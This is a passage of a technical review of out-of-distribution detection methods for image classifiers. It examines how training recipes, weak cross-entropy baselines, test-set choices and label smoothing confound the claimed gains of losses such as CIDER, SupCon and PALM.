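The main table has no row for cross-entropy with KNN, and neither do the CIFAR-10 results. For CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues reused the cross-entropy networks from the earlier KNN paper. The best scoring method they reported for plain cross-entropy had an FPR95 of 37.94%, against 12.95% for CIDER. KNN had already reached 29.15% on the same networks, so including it would have cut the gap from 25 points to 16.

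On CIFAR-10, CIDER hardly improved on SupCon. Average FPR95 was 12.95% for CIDER and 13.66% for SupCon with KNN, and the AUROCs were 97.26% and 97.22%. Yet in the measurements described earlier, CIDER separated novel images from known ones by about 13 degrees more than SupCon did. The extra separation may have helped so little because most of these novel images were already easy to reject.

Repeated experiments also differ by more than this. SupCon with KNN on CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of 11.07% in the 2022 paper and 13.66% in the CIDER paper, so the earlier SupCon result is better than CIDER's. Architecture matters even more. On CIFAR-100, SupCon with KNN had an FPR95 of 37.27% on DenseNet-101 and 60.22% on ResNet-34.

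### Two training recipes

Both papers used a short recipe for cross-entropy and a long one for the other losses.

| | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-100 | SupCon and CIDER, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Views of each image per epoch | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total image views | 5 million | 10 million | 50 million |
| Batch size | not stated | not stated | 512 or 1,024 |
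| Starting learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Learning-rate schedule | tenfold drops | tenfold drops | smooth cosine decay |

A view is one randomly cropped and distorted copy of a training image. SupCon and CIDER use two views of every image in a batch, while ordinary cross-entropy training uses one. Both CIFAR datasets have 50,000 training images, so the totals are

- 50,000 × 100 × 1 = 5 million for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10;
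- 50,000 × 200 × 1 = 10 million for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100;
- 50,000 × 500 × 2 = 50 million for SupCon and CIDER.

The contrastive networks therefore processed ten times as many views on CIFAR-10 and five times as many on CIFAR-100.

Counting views may overstate the difference in training, because larger batches mean fewer weight updates. With batches of 1,024, SupCon's 500 epochs amount to about 24,500 updates. Cross-entropy with batches of 128, a common choice, would make about 39,000 updates in 100 epochs. Neither paper trained cross-entropy for 500 epochs to test which count matters more for detection.

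The long recipe has some justification, because SupCon compares images with one another and usually needs more epochs. The learning rates also differ for a reason. Ming and colleagues found that CIDER did worse when they lowered its starting rate from 0.5 to 0.1, the value used for cross-entropy. Using one recipe for every loss would therefore be unfair in a different way. But the papers lack a comparable search for a good cross-entropy recipe.

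Ming and colleagues did tune CIDER somewhat, varying α, which controls how slowly the class prototypes move, and measuring the average FPR95 on the five novel test sets. The best value, 0.5, gave 46.89%, the figure in their main table. Choosing a setting by its results on the test images tends to make a method look better than it is, although they found that CIDER stayed competitive over a wide range of α. For KNN, Sun and colleagues instead chose k with a separate validation procedure.

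The CIDER paper reports one network trained for 500 epochs with cross-entropy plus SimCLR, a contrastive loss that ignores class labels and pulls together two views of the same image. On CIFAR-100 its FPR95 was 59.62%, about the same as SupCon's 60.22%, though its AUROC was two points lower. On CIFAR-10 its FPR95 was 40.46%, slightly worse than the 38.02% of the 100-epoch cross-entropy network with the energy score. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that more epochs alone are not enough, but the evidence is weak because the two networks also differed in loss and score.

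### What the ablation isolates

Ming and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. They trained CIDER on CIFAR-100 with each of its two loss terms alone and then with both.

| Terms in the loss | Average AUROC | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 85.67 | 75.19 |
| Dispersion only | 54.06 | 2.03 |
| Both | 87.67 | 75.35 |

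A classifier trained with dispersion alone does little better than guessing, which would be right 1% of the time. Adding dispersion to the compactness term raised AUROC by two points with almost no change in accuracy. This comparison isolates the effect of dispersion much better than the main table does.

The compactness term alone (first row) reached 85.67% AUROC, while the ordinary cross-entropy network reached 82.55%. As the derivation above showed, the compactness term is itself a cross-entropy, with rescaled features and averaged prototypes. So about three of the five points between ordinary cross-entropy and full CIDER were gained without the dispersion term.

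Those three points could come from rescaling the features, the projection head, the longer training, the second view, the learning-rate schedule or the switch from the energy score to KNN, since all of these changed at once. An experiment with ordinary cross-entropy, the long recipe and the KNN score would have separated the effect of the loss from most of the other changes, but the paper doesn't include one.

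### How much depends on LSUN

LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, contributes about half of CIDER's FPR95 advantage over SupCon on CIFAR-100. The gaps on all five sets add up to 66.7 points, and LSUN accounts for 32.8 of them. Without LSUN, the average gap in FPR95 falls from 13.3 points to 8.5, and the gap in AUROC falls from 1.5 points to about 0.15.

The same thing happens in the ablation. Without LSUN, compactness alone averages 85.66% AUROC and the full loss 85.50%. Adding the dispersion term raised AUROC on house numbers and textures but lowered it by 6.2 points on Places365 and 1.5 points on iSUN. The Places365 AUROC for compactness alone, 79.63%, matches CIDER's FPR95 on that set in the main table. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, the 85.67% average is wrong too.

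Leaving out one set of five is an arbitrary choice, and other choices favour CIDER. If Places365 is left out instead of LSUN, CIDER's advantage over SupCon grows to 16.4 points of FPR95 and 2.9 points of AUROC. The average is therefore sensitive to which test sets it includes, but this doesn't show that LSUN is a bad test.

Results also vary between training runs. Ming and colleagues trained CIDER three times on CIFAR-100. Its FPR95 on LSUN averaged 22.04%, with a standard deviation of 5.12 points, so the 16.16% in the main table was better than its average. On iSUN, the main-table result of 71.68% was worse than the average of 62.16%. The overall averages were steadier, at 46.45% for FPR95 and 87.60% for AUROC, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.0 points. An AUROC advantage of 1.5 points over a single SupCon result is not much larger than the 1.0-point standard deviation.

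CIDER's advantage depends less on LSUN in other runs. With the three-run averages, removing LSUN shrinks the FPR95 gap from 13.8 points to 10.5. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report a CIDER result that is worse on LSUN, at 30.24%, and much better on iSUN, at 45.97%. By their figures, CIDER's advantage over SupCon is about 19.5 points with or without LSUN. CIDER keeps an FPR95 advantage without LSUN in every version, but the size of that advantage is quite uncertain.

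LSUN could also be easy for the wrong reason, and that depends on which version the researchers used. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced two versions, one made by cropping 32-by-32-pixel patches from the photographs and the other by shrinking whole photographs to that size. Each has a known flaw:

- In the cropped version, according to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), every image in the widely shared download has a black frame two pixels wide. A network could detect the frame without recognising anything about the scene.
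- In the resized version, crude shrinking leaves jagged edges. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) reports that existing detectors have unusually low false positive rates on images shrunk in this way.

Sun and colleagues specify that they used the cropped version of LSUN. Ming and colleagues write only "LSUN", but on CIFAR-10 their LSUN figures for the shared cross-entropy networks match the earlier paper's exactly, so they used the cropped version there. They probably used it on CIFAR-100 too, in which case the resizing flaw is irrelevant.

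It is harder to tell whether the black frame was present. The framed images measure 36 by 36 pixels, but Sun and colleagues describe their test images as 32 by 32. Cropping the framed images to that size around the centre would remove exactly the frame, while shrinking them would keep it. The frame could therefore explain CIDER's result on LSUN, but nothing in either paper confirms this.

### Successors to CIDER

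Later losses keep most of CIDER's design and change its prototypes. Lu and colleagues introduced PALM, which gives each class six prototypes instead of one. Their argument resembles the earlier objection that tight clusters discard variation within a class. PALM's main term replaces the exponential for each class in CIDER's compactness term with a weighted sum over that class's prototypes:

Σ_k w_k exp(z·p_k / τ)

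Here p_k is the k-th prototype of the class, and w_k measures how strongly the image belongs to that prototype. In each batch, an algorithm divides the images of a class among its prototypes so that they are not all assigned to one, then keeps the five largest weights for each image. A second term pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

On CIFAR-100, PALM had an average FPR95 of 28.02% and an AUROC of 93.82%, compared with 40.85% and 89.34% for CIDER in the same table. These PALM results used the Mahalanobis score, but with KNN it still had 30.23% and 92.09%. Over three runs, its FPR95 averaged 31.34%. Detection was worse with only one prototype per class, which suggests that pulling a whole class to one point is not the best use of a long training run.

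The gain did not extend to CIFAR-10, where PALM's FPR95 was 14.96% and CIDER's was 13.01%. PALM is also very sensitive to its temperature:

| Temperature | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 49.70 | 28.02 | 52.88 | 76.82 |
| AUROC | 87.51 | 93.82 | 84.74 | 75.18 |

Doubling PALM's temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 raises FPR95 by 25 points, twice PALM's advantage over CIDER. At 0.3, PALM does worse than cross-entropy with the energy score, at 70.72%. Since 0.1 was already the usual value for these losses, the researchers need not have found it by searching the test results. Still, results this sensitive to one setting make equal tuning important, and the table has no comparable test of settings for cross-entropy.

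Lu and colleagues also compared PALM with cross-entropy on near-OOD images, using the OpenOOD benchmark. For CIFAR-10, PALM had an AUROC of 92.96%, compared with 90.64% for cross-entropy with KNN. For CIFAR-100, PALM scored lower, at 76.89%, compared with 80.18% for cross-entropy with KNN and 80.91% for cross-entropy with the energy score. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, PALM led by more than ten points. Its large gains on scenes, textures and house numbers therefore do not carry over to new objects that resemble the training classes.

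In a separate near-OOD test on CIFAR-100, PALM had the highest average AUROC over four novel sets, 81.76%, followed by SupCon with KNN at 79.04%. Most of that lead came from a set of resized ImageNet images, on which PALM scored 95.03%. Without that set, PALM averages 77.3% and SupCon with KNN averages 77.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the novel set, cross-entropy with plain MSP had the highest AUROC of all the methods, 76.30%, compared with 72.28% for PALM.

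Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed how the prototypes spread out. Their method, DHE, places the prototypes at the corners of a regular simplex, fixes them there, and then trains the network with what is effectively CIDER's compactness term. "Provable" refers mainly to the placement of the prototypes. The paper also includes a theorem linking wider class spacing to fewer accepted novel images, but spacing between known classes cannot guarantee this by itself, as the earlier example of dogs mapped onto cats showed.

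DHE's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 43.52%, against 48.89% for CIDER, but their AUROCs were almost the same, at 87.82% and 87.39%. In the same comparison, T2FNORM, which trains with rescaled features, had an FPR95 of 69.07% and an AUROC of 83.01%, only slightly better than ordinary cross-entropy. Rescaling during training may therefore contribute less than some of the collapse experiments suggested, at least when used alone.

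DHE trains faster than CIDER because it keeps its prototypes fixed. Zou and colleagues measured 41 seconds per epoch for cross-entropy, 50 for DHE and 131 for CIDER. At those speeds, 500 epochs of CIDER would take about 18 hours, and 200 epochs of cross-entropy would take a little over two.

The successor papers did not strengthen the cross-entropy baseline. Lu and colleagues describe a 200-epoch cross-entropy run for CIFAR-100, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 50, 75 and 90. The last 110 epochs would then run at a thousandth of the starting rate, too low to change the network much, so doubling the epochs may have added little useful training. PALM was trained for 500 epochs with a learning rate that fell gradually until the end.

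Their results for cross-entropy with the energy score match those in the CIDER paper to two decimal places on every test set. Zou and colleagues list the same averages, 70.72% and 82.55%. The 2024 and 2025 papers thus appear to compare their own networks, which were trained for 500 epochs, with the same cross-entropy results that appear in the CIDER paper.

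## Does detection track closed-set accuracy across models?

Several of the SupCon networks described above that detected novel images better than cross-entropy networks also classified known images more accurately, which might explain their better detection. Among networks that differ in only one respect, such as depth, the more accurate ones tend to be better detectors. Across networks trained with different recipes, this relation nearly disappears, and some of the most accurate networks are among the worst detectors. Comparing networks of equal accuracy is therefore necessary for a fair test of a loss, but not sufficient.

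### The original correlation

Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with cross-entropy, using MSP as the score, with Adversarial Reciprocal Point Learning (ARPL), and with a variant called ARPL+CS. ARPL gives each known class a learned "reciprocal point" that represents everything the class is not. The network assigns a class a higher probability the further an image's features lie from that class's reciprocal point. ARPL+CS also generates artificial samples that stand in for novel classes, and trains the network to place them equally far from all the reciprocal points.

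Each method ran on five splits of every dataset into known and novel classes. On handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the network learned six classes and had to reject the other four. In another test, it learned four CIFAR-10 classes and had to reject 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The hardest test used TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones.

Vaze and colleagues plotted accuracy against AUROC for each method on each dataset, averaging over the five splits, and found a correlation of 0.95. ARPL pushes images away from reciprocal points and has no term that pulls a class together, so this result doesn't directly cover SupCon or CIDER.

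### Easy and hard datasets on one plot

The 0.95 correlation combines datasets of very different difficulty. Digits are easy to classify, and unfamiliar digits are easy to reject. TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. These differences in difficulty alone could produce a high correlation, even if accuracy had no effect on detection within any one dataset.

These invented results show how far this can go:

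| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 97 | 97 |
| Easy | B | 98 | 96 |
| Easy | C | 99 | 95 |
| Hard | A | 60 | 71 |
| Hard | B | 61 | 70 |
| Hard | C | 62 | 69 |

Over all six rows, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and detection is 0.99. But within each of the two datasets it is −1, so the most accurate loss is the worst detector. The within-dataset correlation is the relevant one for choosing a loss for a particular dataset.

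The number of known classes also varies in the real data, from four to 20. This affects accuracy, because a classifier with more classes has more ways to be wrong, and it may affect detection too. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports that how well detection methods work varies with the number of training classes, and that earlier benchmarks had mostly overlooked this.

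Vaze and colleagues' own data give some idea of how detection varies with accuracy within one dataset. For cross-entropy on TinyImageNet, the standard deviation across the five splits was 4.8 points for accuracy but only 1.4 points for AUROC. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, an extra point of accuracy would correspond to less than 0.3 points of AUROC.

The relation was steeper when they kept TinyImageNet fixed and improved the training recipe. AUROC then rose by about 0.7 points for each point of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93. Better training seems to help detection more than choosing easier classes does. This result supports their claim more strongly than the 0.95 correlation does, because the dataset doesn't change. But most of the recipes added something to the one before, so the result covers only one way of raising accuracy.

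Vaze and colleagues also found the trend less clear at very high accuracies. They suggest that AUROC may be too close to its maximum there for a pattern to show, or that the relation may weaken. This matters for CIFAR-10, where good networks trained with any of these losses classify about 95% of images correctly.

### ImageNet and the transformer exception

A second experiment avoids the problem of pooled datasets. Vaze and colleagues tested networks of many designs, which others had trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, on two sets of a thousand novel classes each from the larger ImageNet-21K. They chose the novel classes by their position in ImageNet's category tree, so that the "hard" set is closer in meaning to the known classes than the "easy" set is.

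The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. A linear fit on accuracy therefore accounts for 77% of the variation in AUROC for hard classes and 40% for easy ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlations rose to 0.99 and 1.00.

Members of the ResNet family differ mainly in size. A larger network may learn better features, which would improve both classification and detection. A near-perfect correlation within one family therefore shows that size helps with both, but we can't infer from it whether a new loss or augmentation that adds two points of accuracy will also improve detection.

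One vision transformer departed from the trend on both sets. (A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, instead of using convolutions as a ResNet does.) This model had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the "novel" classes, so its results are weak evidence of how well a network detects classes it has never seen.

Zhang and colleagues tested transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. ViT-B and Swin-T had accuracies of 81.14% and 81.59%, against 76.18% for ResNet-50. The researchers expected the transformers to be better at detection too, but found no clear advantage. They suspect this is because most detection scores were developed on convolutional networks. ReAct, which caps unusually large features, was one of the two best scores on ResNet-50 but did much worse on the transformers. A variant of the Mahalanobis score worked better on transformers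 than on ResNets.

Detection did not visibly improve with five more points of accuracy, although a score designed for transformers might have shown an improvement. The comparison is also a weak test of the effect of accuracy because the architecture changed too.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, removed that difficulty by keeping the architecture and training data fixed. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes, and none optimized for detection. They tested each network with 21 detection scores on eight datasets of novel images, from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

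They used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the results. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. Overall, accuracy had almost no correlation with AUROC (0.04) or FPR95 (−0.04). However, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe (correlation 0.38). Above that, it had a very weak tendency to fall (−0.08).

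These coefficients aren't directly comparable with those of Vaze and colleagues, because they pool results from different scores and different kinds of novel image. An easy novel dataset raises AUROC for every network, which adds variation that has nothing to do with accuracy. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists the average AUROC of each network, and rank correlations recalculated from those averages show a much stronger pattern:

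| Networks | Number | Rank correlation, accuracy and average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 0.01 |
| Up to the original recipe's accuracy | 30 | 0.76 |
| Above the original recipe's accuracy | 26 | −0.54 |

The rise comes largely from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. Fifteen of the 30 less accurate networks were trained this way. Stronger alterations lowered both accuracy and AUROC, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.96 among these 15 networks, compared with 0.42 among the other 15. As with the ResNet family, the correlation is strongest where the networks differ mainly in one factor.

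The fall also comes from ten networks that used heavily revised recipes from two popular software libraries. Their average AUROC was about 82%, compared with 89% for the original recipe. Among the 15 networks that were more accurate than the original and whose main change was augmentation, the correlation was −0.07, which is essentially no trend. The harm therefore comes from some popular ways of raising accuracy rather than from higher accuracy itself.

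The effect of the recipe is easiest to see among networks of nearly equal accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 | 40.22 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 | 44.60 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| "A3" recipe from the timm library | 77.45 | 79.07 | 72.55 |
| SupCon | 77.37 | 79.02 | 63.43 |

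All six have accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their AUROCs differ by almost 11 points. A researcher who matched models on accuracy but not on the rest of the training recipe could attribute a gap that large to the loss when an augmentation caused it.

SupCon's low position is weak evidence against it. Only four of the 21 scores use just the network's final features, as KNN does. Many of the others use logits, which SupCon does not train, or patterns of activation found in ordinary cross-entropy networks. Using KNN alone, Sun and colleagues found that SupCon performed much better than cross-entropy on ImageNet.

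### Why a more accurate recipe can detect worse

Krumpl and colleagues looked more closely at three of the recipes that raised accuracy but harmed detection. MixUp trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging the network's weights over time.

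The table gives three properties of these networks, followed by FPR95 on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, with the largest logit as the detection score. Calibration error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Feature length is relative to that of TorchVision 2.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average feature length | FPR95 with MLS |
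|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 3.62 | 2.91 | 30.62 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 20.40 | 2.22 | 57.70 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 1.40 | 70.93 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 1.00 | 77.52 |

Each recipe is more accurate than the one above it but also accepts more novel images. Both explanations that Vaze and colleagues gave for their correlation fit these results poorly, because the most accurate of the four networks has by far the largest calibration error, and the feature vectors get shorter rather than longer as accuracy rises.

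A plausible reason is that training on blended labels does not reward full confidence. When an image is labelled 60% cat and 40% ship, making the cat logit as large as possible does not minimise the loss. The logits of known images then shrink towards those of novel images, which removes the difference MLS relies on. The plain cross-entropy training that Vaze and colleagues analysed had no comparable limit on confidence.

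Krumpl and colleagues describe the features from these recipes as compressed. TorchVision 2 does shrink them, reducing their total variance to about a quarter of the original. But its features vary in roughly twice as many directions as the original network's, as measured by effective dimensionality in the same analysis. So the damage does not look like neural collapse, which would leave fewer directions.

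These recipes affect some scores more than others. Detection held up comparatively well with KNN and other scores based on distances or feature statistics, but ReAct's FPR95 rose from 16.75% with the original recipe to 88.55% with TorchVision 2. At the other end of the range, AUROC rises steeply with accuracy for MSP but only modestly for KNN.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a similar effect of MixUp in a much smaller experiment. On CIFAR-10, MixUp raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81% but lowered its average AUROC with MLS from 94.38% to 86.57%. The novel images were all far-OOD.

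On their four open-set tests, where the novel classes resemble the known ones more closely, MixUp slightly raised both accuracy and average AUROC, which went from 90.32% to 90.65%. With MixUp, detection therefore tracked accuracy when the novel classes were similar to the known ones, but departed sharply from that trend when they were dissimilar.

### The relation depends on the score and the novel images

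Zhang and colleagues' published results for seven ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-1K show a similar split between near and far novel images. One network was trained with the standard recipe, and each of the others with a different augmentation. The correlations below are calculated from the networks' accuracies and AUROCs. ASH discards most of an image's features and adjusts the rest before computing a score from the logits.

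| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| ASH | 0.64 | −0.20 |

Seven networks are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, and their accuracies span only three percentage points. But the correlation between accuracy and near-OOD detection with MSP is close to the 0.88 that Vaze and colleagues found on their hard ImageNet classes. Their weaker result on easy classes is also consistent with the results here. Accuracy seems to predict detection best when the novel classes resemble the known ones and the score is based on the network's confidence.

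Part of this link is arithmetic. AUROC gives every known image equal weight, including those the network labels incorrectly, so it is a weighted average:

AUROC = a × AUROC_correct + (1 − a) × AUROC_wrong

Here a is closed-set accuracy, and the other two terms are the AUROCs for correctly and incorrectly labelled known images. Krumpl and colleagues measured both AUROCs, averaged over all their networks. With MSP they were 90.72% and 67.70%, because a network tends to be unsure about the images it gets wrong. If accuracy rises by five points and nothing else changes, overall AUROC rises by 0.05 × 23, or about 1.2 points. With KNN the two values were 89.13% and 83.96%, so the same accuracy gain adds less than 0.3 points. With GRAM, which uses feature statistics from several layers, the two values were practically equal, so the gain adds almost nothing.

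This part of the gain is real, since rejecting fewer known images is useful. But it comes only from some known images no longer getting low MSP scores, and the network hasn't learned anything new about novel classes.

Other large comparisons reach different conclusions, partly for these reasons. Krumpl and colleagues report that Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found a positive correlation between accuracy and detection across many pre-trained networks, but used MSP and varied the architecture. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) also found a positive correlation when they lowered accuracy by training on wrong labels. According to Krumpl and colleagues, this correlation came almost entirely from the correctly labelled images, so the arithmetic above cannot explain it. The networks trained on wrong labels also had accuracies at or below the ordinary level, where Krumpl and colleagues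 also find that detection rises with accuracy.

Wang and colleagues report a positive relation between detection and closed-set accuracy on small datasets and an inverse one on large datasets. Krumpl and colleagues think the inverse relation reflects a narrow choice of models, several of which used outlier exposure, which adds training images that stand in for novel ones. These images can change detection a lot without changing accuracy much. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, outlier exposure raised AUROC with MLS from 94.38% to 98.58%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

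Krumpl and colleagues tested four versions of the transformer ViT-B/16, all trained only on ImageNet-1K, and found higher accuracy without better detection, as with the more accurate ResNets. None of the four had seen the novel classes, so pre-training cannot explain this result, although it could explain the result for the transformer in the original study.

### What to match before crediting a loss

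ARPL's results show why any comparison of losses still needs to include accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ARPL on four datasets, and the table compares its far-OOD results to those of cross-entropy with MSP.

| Training data | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, ARPL | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, ARPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06 | 93.66 | 90.73 | 89.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25 | 70.70 | 77.76 | 73.69 |
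| ImageNet-200 | 86.37 | 83.95 | 90.13 | 89.23 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.18 | 75.87 | 85.23 | 85.50 |

ARPL detected novel classes worse than cross-entropy where it was also clearly less accurate, and the largest gap in accuracy came with the largest gap in AUROC. On ImageNet-1K, both accuracy and AUROC were almost equal. ARPL's CIFAR-100 result may therefore reflect a worse classifier rather than a flaw in how ARPL treats novel images.

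But a less accurate network can be the better detector, depending on the score. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the ARPL+CS network was 91.02% accurate, 4.4 points below their cross-entropy network. Its far-OOD AUROC was slightly higher with MLS (95.05% against 94.38%) but lower with MSP (93.07% against 93.41%).

If a new loss improves both accuracy and AUROC, that doesn't yet show that it improves novel-class detection beyond what the accuracy gain explains. To test this, researchers need to compare it with a cross-entropy network of similar accuracy, trained with a similar recipe and tested with several scores. The recipe matters as much as the accuracy. For example, using CutMix to bring cross-entropy up to SupCon's accuracy would probably make cross-entropy worse at detecting novel classes, which would make SupCon look better than it is.

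Vaze and colleagues point out that papers on open-set methods often don't report closed-set accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much of a gain comes from better classification. Zhang and colleagues could not list CIDER's accuracy on any dataset because its official code did not include the exact evaluation.

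## What happens when the cross-entropy baseline is trained properly

A carefully trained cross-entropy classifier matches ARPL+CS, a method that had appeared to beat cross-entropy by an average of 14 AUROC points across six benchmarks. But ARPL+CS does not pull classes into clusters, so this result doesn't show whether SupCon or CIDER beats well-tuned cross-entropy. Two later studies tested SupCon and related losses with similar training recipes. SupCon performed about as well as cross-entropy on small benchmarks. The studies' results conflict on harder benchmarks, and each study put one side at a disadvantage.

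### A baseline trained for 30 epochs

For years, papers on open-set recognition compared their methods with a cross-entropy classifier that had an AUROC of 57.7% on TinyImageNet. The figure comes from a 2018 paper by Neal and colleagues that introduced OSRCI, which generates artificial images to stand in for novel classes. Vaze and colleagues checked the paper's released code and found that it trained every model for only 30 epochs.

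The comparison was fair within the 2018 paper, where OSRCI also trained for 30 epochs and reached 58.6%. It became unfair when later papers copied the 57.7% baseline and compared it with networks that had trained for longer. ARPL+CS, for example, had a published AUROC of 78.2%, which gave it an apparent lead of 20.5 points. When Vaze and colleagues trained the cross-entropy baseline for 100 epochs with the settings from the ARPL paper, it reached 68.9%. More than half of the lead therefore came from the old baseline's short training.

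### Retraining step by step

Vaze and colleagues then improved the training in stages, keeping the loss and the small convolutional network the same. They averaged the results over five splits of TinyImageNet. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it, except that RandAugment replaces Cutout.

| Change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| MLS instead of MSP | 64.3 | 69.6 |
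| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Cutout | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| RandAugment | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, two restarts | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Each restart returns the learning rate to its starting value. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually over the first 20 epochs. Cutout blanks out part of each training image, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions. Vaze and colleagues left the ensemble out of their comparisons with other methods, so their final figure for cross-entropy is 83.0%.

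They chose the augmentation and smoothing settings by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, without using any images of novel classes. This makes the gains more convincing than those from settings tuned on the test sets.

The gain in AUROC per point of accuracy varies greatly between steps. Moving to 200 epochs with the cosine schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC, a ratio of about 0.4. Label smoothing added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 of AUROC, a ratio of about 2.7. Cutout slightly raised AUROC and slightly lowered accuracy. Training can therefore improve detection in ways other than raising accuracy, even though the two rise together down the table.

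The arithmetic link between accuracy and AUROC also cannot explain the effect of label smoothing. In the ImageNet networks described earlier, MSP's AUROC was 23 points higher for images the networks classified correctly than for those they misclassified. With that gap, a 1.7-point gain in accuracy would raise AUROC by only about 0.4 points.

A baseline can be strong with a different network and fewer than 600 epochs of training. Wang and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original study, trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and reached 81.31% on TinyImageNet using MLS.

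### Label smoothing can also hurt

Label smoothing moves some of the probability in each training label from the correct class to all classes equally:

y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/C

Here y is the original label, with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, C is the number of classes and ε sets the strength. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues used an extreme value, ε = 0.9. With 20 classes, the formula gives the correct class a target of only 14.5% and each of the others 4.5%. On the other five standard benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, the best ε was zero, so label smoothing did not contribute to cross-entropy's strong CIFAR-10 results.

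Other researchers have found that label smoothing harms detection. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on images from other datasets. Smoothing lowered AUROC at every strength they tried, and stronger smoothing lowered it more. They compare smoothing to outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given a stand-in for a novel image. Label smoothing pushes the predictions for known images towards the same even spread, which makes known and novel images harder to separate.

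Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, offer a more detailed explanation for a related task, rejecting known-class images that the network mislabels. They compared networks that differed only in smoothing strength, and worked out how smoothing changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the largest logit. The change is

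ε(1 − P_error) − ε/C

where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With ε = 0.1 and a thousand classes, this is about 0.1 for a prediction that is certainly right, 0.05 for one with even odds and almost zero for one that is certainly wrong. Training moves logits against the gradient, so smoothing pushes the largest logit down most on the images that the network gets right. The network's right and wrong answers then become harder to tell apart by confidence.

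The effect was larger on unfamiliar-looking images. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and kept the 10% of images with the most confident predictions. Among the sketches they kept, the error rate was 6.4% without label smoothing, 17.8% with ε = 0.1 and 27.4% with ε = 0.3. Rescaling the logits after training reversed much of the effect in their ImageNet tests.

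Xia and colleagues leave the effect of smoothing on novel-class detection to later work. Their argument should carry over if novel images behave like misclassified ones, an assumption that also led Vaze and colleagues to expect MLS to work. In that case, smoothing should harm detection on TinyImageNet, but it helped.

One possible reason is that the novel classes in TinyImageNet come from the same source as the known ones, while Lee and Cheon used other datasets. But this can't be the whole explanation. Kundu, Patil and Jaja (2025), in *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning*, tested smoothing on photographs of aircraft, where the known and novel classes also share a source. Smoothing lowered the area under cross-entropy's OSCR curve from 82.38% to 78.94% on easier novel classes and from 73.95% to 71.72% on harder ones. They used the smoothing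 strength that Vaze and colleagues had tuned for accuracy. A researcher who wants the strongest cross-entropy baseline should therefore test it with and without smoothing, using validation data that include some classes held out of training.

### The same recipe for the rivals

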